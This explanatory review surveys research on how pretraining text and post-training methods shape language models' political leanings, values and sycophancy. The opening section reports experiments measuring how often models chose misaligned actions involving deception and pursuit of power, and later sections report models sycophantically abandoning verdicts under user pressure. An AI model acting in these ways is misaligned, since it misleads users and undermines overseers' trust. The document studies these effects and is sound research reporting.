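The last row is the strongest result. Each article question had nearly 3,000 documents written around it, which comes close to teaching the answers, but the effect was just as large on the textbook questions. The evidence for the opposite effect is weaker. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made no difference to the textbook questions, and a model that guessed would score about 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% might mean very little. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI makes models behave worse. Tice and colleagues ran each version only once because of the cost, so they can't say how much the scores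 would vary between identical runs.

They then gave all four models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt telling the assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them was 36 points before post-training and 25 after.

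The model with the badly behaved documents, however, ended up better behaved than the one from ordinary web text. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply picked up the behavior in their pretraining text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model whose pretraining included clear examples of it. The safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, whereas the test scenarios were about deception and the pursuit of power by the AI itself. A company that trained directly against those behaviors might close more of the gap.

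The researchers also varied when the documents were added. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in the last 1% of base-model training. (These figures are higher than the 9% above, which depends on the system prompt.) A small addition at the end therefore had almost as much effect as ten times the amount spread over the whole run, which makes further pretraining a more reasonable substitute for the full experiment than it might seem, at least for a model of this size.

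### Documents about compassion for animals

A smaller study, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), found much less persistence. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose concern for animals because developers pay it little attention, so other training was unlikely to interfere. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 2,500 to 3,000 documents from a template, many in the style of institutional reports. The documents contain no instructions to care about animals. Instead, the template credits "Berkeley research" with finding that empathy for other species emerges by itself when developers train an assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest.

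They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on questions with compassionate answers, then tested both on 26 questions about situations that affect animals. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other 40.4%. The comparison is uneven, because the documents supplied about 5.1 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million. For a fairer comparison, they trained a model in the same way on documents about urban density. It scored 44.8%, against 55.7% for the animal version in that experiment, so the content of the documents affected the score. The animal documents also raised scores for compassion toward humans, even though they never mention humans.

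The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000, which is not a significant difference. These results give little support to Brazilek and Tidmarsh's conclusion that training on documents is the more robust method, since the first copy lost about 25 points while the second gained 11. The gain probably has little to do with animals. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised an untouched base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, which suggests that the test partly measures how well a model answers questions.

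Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain why their effect faded and that of Tice and colleagues did not. They added documents to a model that had already been through instruction tuning, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before any post-training. The smallest addition in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments was also about 500 million tokens, roughly a hundred times as much text as Brazilek and Tidmarsh added. Nobody has varied order and quantity separately, so it is unclear which of them makes a leaning last.

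### Who the source is when the text is the cause

These experiments identify a text as the cause of an answer, but many people help write and spread a text. Suppose an assistant describes the National People's Congress in the wording of a Chinese government script. Officials wrote the script, and editors at party and commercial newspapers printed it. But only 12% of the matching pages in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, and a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer reused the wording on two of the ten sites with the most matches. Common Crawl then collected the pages, the makers of CulturaX cleaned them and removed duplicates, and a developer may have chosen to train on the result. Waight and colleagues believe that the scripts' influence on models has so far been indirect and unintended.

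Site owners also affect the balance by withholding text. State outlets often publish without a paywall, while independent newspapers increasingly charge readers, and some, including the *New York Times*, are suing to keep their articles out of training data. Censors delete criticism before any crawler can find it. These decisions change the mix of text that reaches the model, but the missing documents can't be counted.

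The people who select the text have the most direct control. Tice and colleagues changed their models' behavior by filtering the text, and changed it far more by adding 1% of text written for the purpose. Developers who commission such text also become its authors, and so, to some degree, does the model that writes it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same template to three models. The documents from Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, those from Claude Haiku 4.5 to 38.4% and those from Grok 4 Fast to 37.3%. They attribute the higher score to the quality of Gemini's documents, but the same Gemini model also graded the answers and may have favored its own style.

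Developers can only select from text that already exists. A developer who wants a fairer account of Turkmenistan's government in Turkmen can remove the state's pages, but there may be few others to replace them. The developer could instead translate text from other languages or have a model write it, but either way would become partly the author of the pretraining text.

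## Models compared before and after post-training

Researchers who cannot retrain a model can still compare two versions of it. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and several other developers publish both a base model and the assistant they built from it. Both versions learned from the same pretraining text, so if they answer the same test differently, something the developer did after pretraining should explain the difference. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing what the pretraining text contains, so it is useful for published models whose training data are secret.

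Comparing a model before and after post-training is fair only if the test measures the same thing in both versions, but pretraining does not prepare a model to answer questionnaires. The "base" model must also have had only pretraining, which outsiders often cannot verify.

### Opinion polls

In an early comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Catholics or people over 65.

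Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and it is higher the less the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. Suppose a question has four answers from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group says "a great deal". A model that always chooses the second answer scores 0.67 with that group, and one that always chooses the last scores 0.

The base models were most similar to moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic respondents, while OpenAI's tuned models were most similar to liberal, well-educated, high-income and less religious ones. The base model davinci had similarity scores of 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, scored lower with both groups, at 0.721 and 0.661. It was closer to liberals than to very conservative people because its similarity to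 very conservative people was much lower than davinci's, not because it was more similar to liberals.

This is partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. Its answers were close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates, and they expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. On religion, its answers still aligned with those of conservatives.

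AI21's tuned model stayed similar to its base models. Santurkar and colleagues had to rely on the companies' incomplete descriptions to tell base models from tuned ones, and they warn that one AI21 model described as a base model may already have been instruction-tuned. This similarity is therefore weak evidence that post-training can leave a model's opinions unchanged.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers a more mundane explanation for what the base models did. The researchers asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census questionnaire that covers topics such as sex, income and health insurance. The models favored whichever answer was labeled "A". After the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models' choices were close to evenly split on each question. For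 example, a model that answers at random would answer yes half the time when asked if it gave birth in the past year, although most Americans answer no.

A model that answers at random will look most like the group whose answers are most evenly spread. On the four-answer question above, it would score 1 with an evenly divided group and 0.5 with the unanimous one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained which groups the models seemed to represent, including on surveys that earlier studies had used. So the base models' resemblance to moderate and lower-income Americans may only mean that these groups are more divided. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their tests with the answers in other orders, but that corrects for a preference for "A", not for random answering.

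### Political statements answered in free text

Letting models write their answers avoids the preference for "A". In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They presented three versions of each statement (the original, a rewording and a reversal) with ten different introductions and collected three answers to each combination, for 88,110 responses. Nine of the introductions allowed free text. A classifier labeled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and the researchers combined the labels into a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

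The base versions of Falcon, Llama and Mistral scored around zero, and their instruction-tuned versions all scored further left. None of the 11 models was clearly on the right, and the furthest left were only about halfway to the end of the scale. GPT-4 was near the center, so post-training does not always produce a clear lean.

The zeros are harder to interpret, because models that agree with everything, answer at random or never take a side all score zero. The researchers included reversed statements so that a model that agreed with both a claim and its opposite would not count as biased, which is sensible for an assistant. Llama 2 7B's zero is an average of opposite leanings. The base model was well to the right when the question began "Please respond to the provided statement" and moderately to the left when it began "Give your opinion on the provided statement". Its chat version was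 on the left even with the first wording.

Faulborn and colleagues acknowledge that completing a prompt may not be the best way to measure bias in a base model. They also used far fewer answers from the base models, to keep the quality high, and the estimates for these models are more uncertain. The safer conclusion is that post-training made the models' political positions consistent across wordings, and that the resulting positions were left of center.

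### Biden and Trump

In some tests, the base models already lean. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) had 18 tuned models and three base models vote between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times each, before Biden withdrew from the 2024 election. The tuned versions of the three base models voted for Biden every time.

| Base model | Votes for Biden | Votes for Trump |
|---|---|---|
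| Qwen1.5-72B (Alibaba) | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 85 | 15 |
| Mixtral 8×7B (Mistral) | 47 | 53 |

Qwen's base model was already at the maximum, so this test could not have detected a further move toward Biden. All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when the prompt listed him first, so they may reflect the order of the names more than a weaker preference for Biden.

Potter and colleagues also asked about the two candidates' policies on 45 topics and rated the answers with a dictionary that scores words as positive or negative. On neutrally worded questions, the base models' answers scored 0.127 higher for Biden's policies than for his opponent's, and the tuned models' answers scored 0.184 higher, so about two-thirds of the gap existed before post-training. On questions about the policies' negative effects, the gap was 0.012 in the base models and 0.117 in the tuned ones, so nearly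 all of it arose in post-training. Word scores are a crude measure, since a factual account of deportations will contain more negative words than one of child care, but that problem affects both versions. The researchers did not determine which part of post-training strengthened the lean.

### Which country was in the right

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) goes furthest in attributing models' default leanings to post-training. It compares the base and chat versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each from a different company. Three of the companies are Western (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI).

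The test used short scenarios about two countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second's airspace, and the second shoots it down. The model must say which country acted more justifiably, A or B, and then which acted less justifiably. The researchers used 28 pairs of countries, put the names in both orders, and made each country the aggressor in turn. They based the main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models' answers usually flipped between the two questions, as they should if a model really prefers one country.

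Results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model picks China over the other country, so zero means no preference. In English, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 as a base model to +2.91 as a chat model. The base model slightly favored the other country, with odds of 0.86 to 1 for China, while the chat model favored China at about 18 to 1, a roughly 21-fold increase in the odds. The "18×" in the paper's abstract is the chat model's odds, not the 21-fold increase. The other Chinese companies' models moved much less.

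| Chinese model | Base, log-odds | Chat, log-odds | Odds for China, base | Odds for China, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.63 to 1 | 0.49 to 1 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, therefore shifted in the direction expected from where their developer is based. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3%.

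The Western models fit the pattern only in that they became less favorable to China after post-training, and they did not always favor their maker's country. Mistral's chat model was against France when asked in English (−1.46) and favored it only when asked in French (+0.45). Two of the seven pairs are also doubtful. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on "A" or "B", so its score reflects very little of what it would have written. GLM's base model behaved unlike the other six, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had already trained it on instruction-style data. Without these two pairs, four of the remaining five models moved in the expected direction.

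Qwen is the best evidence against the corpus as the source of the preference for China. Bladon and Bent describe its pretraining text as mostly Chinese, and Waight and colleagues found in *State Media Control* that extra Chinese text made Llama 2 friendlier to China's government. If the corpus alone decided the matter, Qwen's base model would have favored China too. The chat version's preference averaged +3.10 on politically sensitive subjects and +3.09 on procedural ones such as trade and airspace, although it varied by topic, from +0.54 on technology export controls to +4.95 on sovereignty. It even extended to invented countries, with "Zhaodong" rated highest and "Bretherland" lowest.

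But the base models were not quite neutral either. All except GLM's scored slightly against China, and the lowest score (−0.73) means odds of about two to one against it. All seven also became more favorable to China, by 0.06 to 0.81, when the scenarios were in Chinese. Chinese text in the pretraining data could explain this shift, but Claude translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which may have had the same effect.

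The size of Qwen's shift also depends on the format. When the researchers asked for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer, its odds for China fell from 18:1 to about 2.3:1, and its final letter choices favored China about as often as the other country. Qwen's prose would probably show a much weaker preference than the 18:1 odds suggest.

### Partisan voices in Llama 3.1

A base model can score as neutral on average because it writes in many voices. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Tam also ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the assistant version and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The probe gives a direction along which a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

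Tam then gave both versions 84 prompts, on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak, and scored them along the same direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 and the assistant's from −0.01 to 0.39, so the range shrank more than fourfold. The assistant's text was also more neutral. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and it wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". It described the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own terms, and wrote about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". The assistant described Medicare for All neutrally. On abortion, it began by calling the subject complex and then listed arguments.

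The base model's answers were therefore partisan in most of these cases, but the side they favored depended on the prompt, as we would expect from a model that continues a text the way it began. Averaging over such prompts could give a score near zero even though few individual answers are neutral.

The scores need more caution than the texts. Tam trained the probe on the assistant, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all, and a fourfold smaller range does not necessarily mean a fourfold drop in partisanship. Settling this would require a second probe trained on the base model. Even the assistant's scores reflect more than political position. Its average score was on the Republican side (0.17) although its answers were balanced. Tam attributes this partly to a formal style with numbered points, which happened to be more common in the Republican tweets.

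She concludes that post-training taught the assistant a norm of neutrality without removing the model's knowledge of partisanship. The assistant can still distinguish a Republican tweet from a Democratic one but no longer writes like either. Meta's post-training consisted of rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (keeping the best of several generated answers as new training examples) and DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

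Tam also suggests that the left lean in other studies may be an artifact of forced-choice tests. That can't fully explain it, because Faulborn and colleagues found the lean mostly with free text. Unfinished sentences about abortion also invite a model to summarize the debate, and it may be less even-handed when a user asks for a blog post. Results from a single 8-billion-weight model from 2024 can't show how common such neutrality is.

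If knowledge of partisanship survives post-training, preferences that appear only in the assistant may already have been present in the base model without affecting its answers. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tests this idea for seven kinds of cue that can sway a model's answer, such as a user suggesting one. The researchers ran the base model on prompts where the tuned model had either given way to the cue or resisted it, and checked whether the base model's internal activations could be used to tell the two groups apart. They found a clear signal only for the suggested answer. For the other six cues, post-training seems to have created most or all of the susceptibility. These cues have little to do with politics, but the same test would be worth running on Qwen's preference for China.

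### When the base model has already seen instructions

Comparing a model only before and after post-training cannot show when a change happened. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. In a typical trial, the narrator of a short story has put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict ("wrong") so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then said he was fairly confident that the act was acceptable, and the model gave a second verdict. The study measured yielding as how much more often the model abandoned the first verdict after the user's disagreement than after an irrelevant remark.

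In most of the models, yielding was already present before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, just when the developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining. In Apertus, yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training raised yielding in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11.

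These results make the boundary between pretraining and post-training less clear, and the paired design depends on that boundary. If a developer mixes example conversations into the end of pretraining, a comparison of the base model with the assistant will count their influence as part of pretraining and understate what written instructions and answers contribute. Older models such as Llama 2 may allow a cleaner comparison than recent ones.

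Post-training also changes which questions a model yields on, a larger change that the averages don't show. Huang and Cai tested whether a base model's behavior predicted which of the 240 questions the released model would yield on, after accounting for verdicts that changed without any pressure. On a scale where the released model scores 1, the median base model scored 0.03. Checkpoints after SFT scored higher, and those after preference optimization usually predicted most of the pattern. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant are both built on the Llama 3.1 8B base, but in the peanut story, the user's opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's assistant.

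A model could keep the same average political score through post-training and still show its leanings on a different set of issues, which comparing only total scores would not reveal. This may not happen to political stances in the way it happens to sycophancy, since the trials used English questions with two possible verdicts. Huang and Cai add that training data, objectives, model size and length of training all change together in their checkpoints, so they can say when a change happened but not which of these factors caused it.

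### What "post-training" includes

Most before-and-after studies have this problem more severely, because the difference between the two versions combines the effects of the example answers, the annotators' rankings and the company's rules. A new leaning could also be a side effect of training for something else. For example, annotators who reward warm, protective answers might teach a model to sympathize with tenants even if no one ranked an answer about housing.

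Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training or safety training, or tell a deliberate effort to favor China from a side effect of training for helpfulness. They acknowledge too that they cannot fully distinguish a preference that post-training installs from one that it only makes detectable by the test. Their title's claim, "It's the humans, not the data," goes further than this evidence. The example answers and rankings used in post-training are also data, and other models wrote some of them. The study does not measure what any human annotator thought about China.

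Post-training also changes how a model responds to a test. Chat models often need specially formatted prompts, and Bladon and Bent had to correct the scores of GLM and Yi because these models began their answers with a line break or a bracket. Without the correction, Yi's shift had the wrong sign. Bladon and Bent also added a sentence about valid perspectives on both sides to the chat models' prompts, but removing it for Qwen and Mistral barely changed the results.

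### How base models can be near neutral and still lean like their corpora

Ceron and colleagues found that base models' stances correlate with those of their training corpora, while Faulborn and colleagues found base models to be roughly neutral. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites both findings together, and they conflict less than they seem to.

A correlation depends on the pattern of scores but not on their size. A base model whose scores on Ceron's eight issues were all a tenth of the corpus's would still correlate with it perfectly, even though its average lean would be close to zero. The studies also tested different models. Most of Ceron's pairs come from OLMo 3, which was trained on instructions before its base version was finished, while Faulborn and colleagues tested older models.

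The mixture of voices in a base model can also hide its leaning. Suppose a base model completes sentences about rent control 100 times, and 60 of the completions argue for it because most of the pages it learned from do. A test with varied wording and a few incoherent answers might well score this as neutral. After preference optimization, the assistant argues for rent control 98 times out of 100. A before-and-after comparison correctly attributes the 38-point increase to post-training, but the direction came from the corpus. Post-training would then determine how reliably the model takes a position, and pretraining which position it takes. This account fits text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on one answer, and Llama 3, which went from 85 votes for Biden to 100.

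But sharpening an existing tendency can't explain the result for Qwen 2.5, whose base model did not favor China, and it poorly explains the result for Mixtral, which went from 47 votes for Biden to 100. In both cases post-training seems to have supplied the direction as well, unless the base model had a preference that the test missed. Separating the two explanations would require prompting the base model on each issue with many different wordings, counting how often it argues for each side, and checking whether the assistant ends up on the side that was already more common.

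## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning data and method

Researchers can separate the effects of the example answers, the rankings and the training method, which before-and-after comparisons cannot do, by post-training several copies of one base model themselves and changing only the data or the method from copy to copy.

Two studies provide most of the evidence. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved checkpoints throughout post-training to see when a model's stances changed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, mixed the survey answers of two groups of Americans in fixed proportions and measured which group the trained model agreed with.

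### Measuring how far and how fast a stance moves

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion weights. They took 550 test questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. There were 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model wrote five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

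Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three probabilities over a training stage:

drift magnitude = probability at the end − probability at the start

If the neutral probability on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, its drift magnitude is 0.38, and the probabilities of support and opposition must fall by 0.38 between them. Drift time is how early the change came:

drift time = steps until the probability is close to its highest or lowest value ÷ total steps in the stage

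"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that value. A drift time of 0.09 means the probability got close to that value after 9% of the training.

### Example answers move stances early

The researchers fine-tuned each base model on one of two public datasets. WildChat's training set contains about 256,000 conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains about 47,000 instructions with answers, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples. Neither dataset's makers meant to teach political values.

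Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of support by 0.15. The WildChat run had about 6,000 steps and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so 0.09 is roughly the first checkpoint after the start, and the change may have come even sooner.

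The stances in the datasets match these results. Among examples related to the test questions, GPT-4o labeled 72.3% of those in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive. Since both runs used the same base model, the comparison is much better evidence of causation than a correlation between a model and its corpus. The size of the shift is harder to interpret, because WildChat has more than five times as many examples as Alpaca and so gave the model much more training.

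Alpaca's supportive answers also don't amount to a left lean, because they appeared across all the topics, and supporting immigration is a left-leaning position while supporting the death penalty is usually a conservative one. Bhatia and colleagues connect the pattern with earlier findings that synthetic instruction data tend to be overly agreeable. A model trained on such data might write a favorable briefing on rent control because the request mentions it, and an equally favorable one on deregulation.

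### Ranked answers usually move them less

The researchers then continued training with preference optimization on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used three methods: PPO (whose reward model may introduce its own biases), DPO, and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. They conclude that preference optimization with these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". Their UltraFeedback results fit this conclusion on abortion but not on climate change.

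| Change in probability of support | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

SimPO's shift on climate change is almost twice the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration. The researchers present the Alpaca shift as evidence that SFT gives a model a distinct set of values. A low drift time only means that a change came early, though the researchers also cite the low drift times as a sign that little changed. The WildChat run had one of the lowest drift times and one of the largest shifts.

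Most of the added support came from answers that had been neutral. This may be because UltraFeedback's ratings are based partly on helpfulness, and a model that learns to refuse less often will take sides more often, even if no rater preferred one side. The study did not test this.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect of preference optimization to the data. In most pairs from both datasets, the better and worse answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, so training on them does little to change the model's position. For example, if both candidate briefings favor rent control, ranking the shorter one higher teaches the model to be brief.

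To test this explanation, they built a dataset of paired answers that differ widely in values. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answer as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer as better in the other. The table shows the results for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

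| Method | Immigration: support, when the data favor support | Immigration: opposition, when the data favor opposition | Abortion: support, when the data favor support | Abortion: opposition, when the data favor opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference optimization can overturn the stances a model has after SFT if the ranked answers take different stances and the method allows large changes. PPO changed this model little because it penalizes answers that differ greatly from what the SFT model would have written, and a weaker penalty led to larger changes. SimPO's training signal fades once the better answer scores higher than the other by a set margin.

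The researchers also conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already tends toward and moves the model only partway when training pushes against them. The abortion results don't fit this conclusion, because DPO moved the model at least as far toward opposition as toward support. The conclusion fits SimPO better.

Whether PPO preserved what SFT taught depended on the starting model. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO with data favoring opposition raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. The published changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca are identical in every cell, so at least one set must be a mistake, but either set would show that PPO can change what SFT taught.

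### A majority in the data can become a larger one in the answers

Real post-training data rarely contain only one side's opinions, so Liu and colleagues asked what a model learns from a mixture. They used the Pew Research questions that Santurkar and colleagues collected and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans.

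They used half of the questions for training, each in 25 rewordings, and held back the other half. For each pair of groups they built eleven versions of the data, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer as the correct one rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, in five ways. All five began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model produces several answers to a prompt, eight in this case, and learns to favor those that earn more reward than average.

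The agreement score compares how often the model gives each group's most common answer. If *p* is the first group's share of the training data, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model matches the first and second group, then

Agr(*p*) = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data:

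Amp(*p*) = Agr(*p*) − *p* if *p* > 0.5, and *p* − Agr(*p*) if *p* < 0.5

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the model gives the Democratic answer to 72, the Republican answer to 18 and some other answer to 10. Its agreement score is 72/90, or 0.80, and its amplification score is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. If it had given 54 Democratic answers and 36 Republican ones, its agreement score would be 0.60 and its amplification score −0.10, meaning that it still leaned Democratic, but less than its training data.

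The next table shows the published amplification scores, in hundredths, averaged over the three models and the three pairs of groups. The largest possible average is 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

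Amplification appeared in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and path on questions the training covered, but in only two on questions it did not cover. The models still leaned toward the majority on the uncovered questions, so the training affected more than the questions it contained. That lean was usually weaker than in the data, and it stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples.

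Some of the amplification comes from how the score is calculated. The same question probably appeared in training with both groups' answers, in roughly the proportions of the mixture. A model that learned a 70–30 split perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7. Because the score counts only a model's most probable answer, this model would be scored as agreeing with Democrats almost every time.

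Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities and still found amplification, though less of it. Their second score compares the model with how each group's members answered, and the two groups often answered similarly. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two answers, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 leans further Democratic than either group and gets the maximum score of 1, even though it has again only copied its data. Users may not care whether a model copies or amplifies its data, since an assistant that reliably gives its most probable answer will show them one side much more often than the data did.

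A larger problem is that the models seem to have learned option numbers as well as opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the trend usually reversed too, and more Democratic training data led to more Republican answers. A model that had learned an opinion would have chosen the same answer in either order. The test also involved no free text, so it is weak evidence of how the same mixture would affect a written briefing.

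Two variations make the result more relevant to real assistants. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. This fits Bladon and Bent's finding that brief reasoning greatly weakened Qwen's preference for China. The researchers also mixed in up to five times as many general-knowledge questions as opinion questions, and the amplification persisted after SFT. Even at the highest dilution, opinion questions made up a sixth of the data, far more than the share of political content that Ceron and colleagues found in real post-training sets.

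### Undoing a lean

Developers who discover an unwanted lean usually try to train it away. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on eleven Llama models that agreed with the two parties to different degrees after SFT, with scores for agreement with Democrats ranging from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each model further on every mixture.

A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data, between 40% and 60% Democratic, removed any of these leans. DPO on balanced data changed them little. To bring a strongly Republican model back to the middle, DPO needed data with a clear majority of Democratic answers, and stronger leans required larger majorities.

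GRPO could not restore equal agreement in some models, whatever the mixture. When DPO and then GRPO followed SFT, this was true of 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models and 8 of the 11 OLMo models. A likely reason is that GRPO relies on differences among a model's own answers. If a model gives the Republican answer eight times out of eight, none of its answers scores above the average, so training has little to reinforce.

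The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may also explain why SFT shifts a model's values more than the other methods do. Both studies followed common practice and used lower learning rates after SFT. Liu and colleagues used a rate for SFT that was 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. Bhatia and colleagues used a rate for SFT that was 40 times the rate for PPO and SimPO but only twice the rate for DPO, the method that moved stances furthest when the ranked answers disagreed. The follow-up runs in *Value Drifts* varied the settings specific to each method but not the learning rate. The claim that SFT sets a model's values therefore applies most safely to the usual setup, in which the learning rate is lower after SFT.

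Models with the same score can also differ in how firmly they hold a lean. Liu and colleagues halved the change that the last stage of training had made to the weights. Among two-stage models that leaned Democratic at the end, those that had also leaned Democratic after the first stage switched only 1% of their Democratic answers to the Republican one, compared with 59% for those that had leaned Republican after the first stage. The two groups would have had similar scores in an audit of the finished models.

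### Leanings inherited from another model

Bhatia and colleagues used two SFT datasets whose answers came from OpenAI's models. They examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which often declined to discuss sensitive subjects. Much of the neutrality that the Llama model learned therefore came from GPT-3.5 rather than from Meta.

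Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, the tuned model that Santurkar and colleagues found closer to liberals than to conservatives. Its supportive answers shifted Llama in a different direction from WildChat's refusals, although the same company built both source models. A developer who fine-tunes on another model's answers ends up with that model's defaults on the prompts in question, and those defaults are hard to predict from which company built the model.

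Filtering out political examples may not solve this, because a model can pass on a trait through answers unrelated to it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which a system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers alone often starts to name owls when asked about animals.

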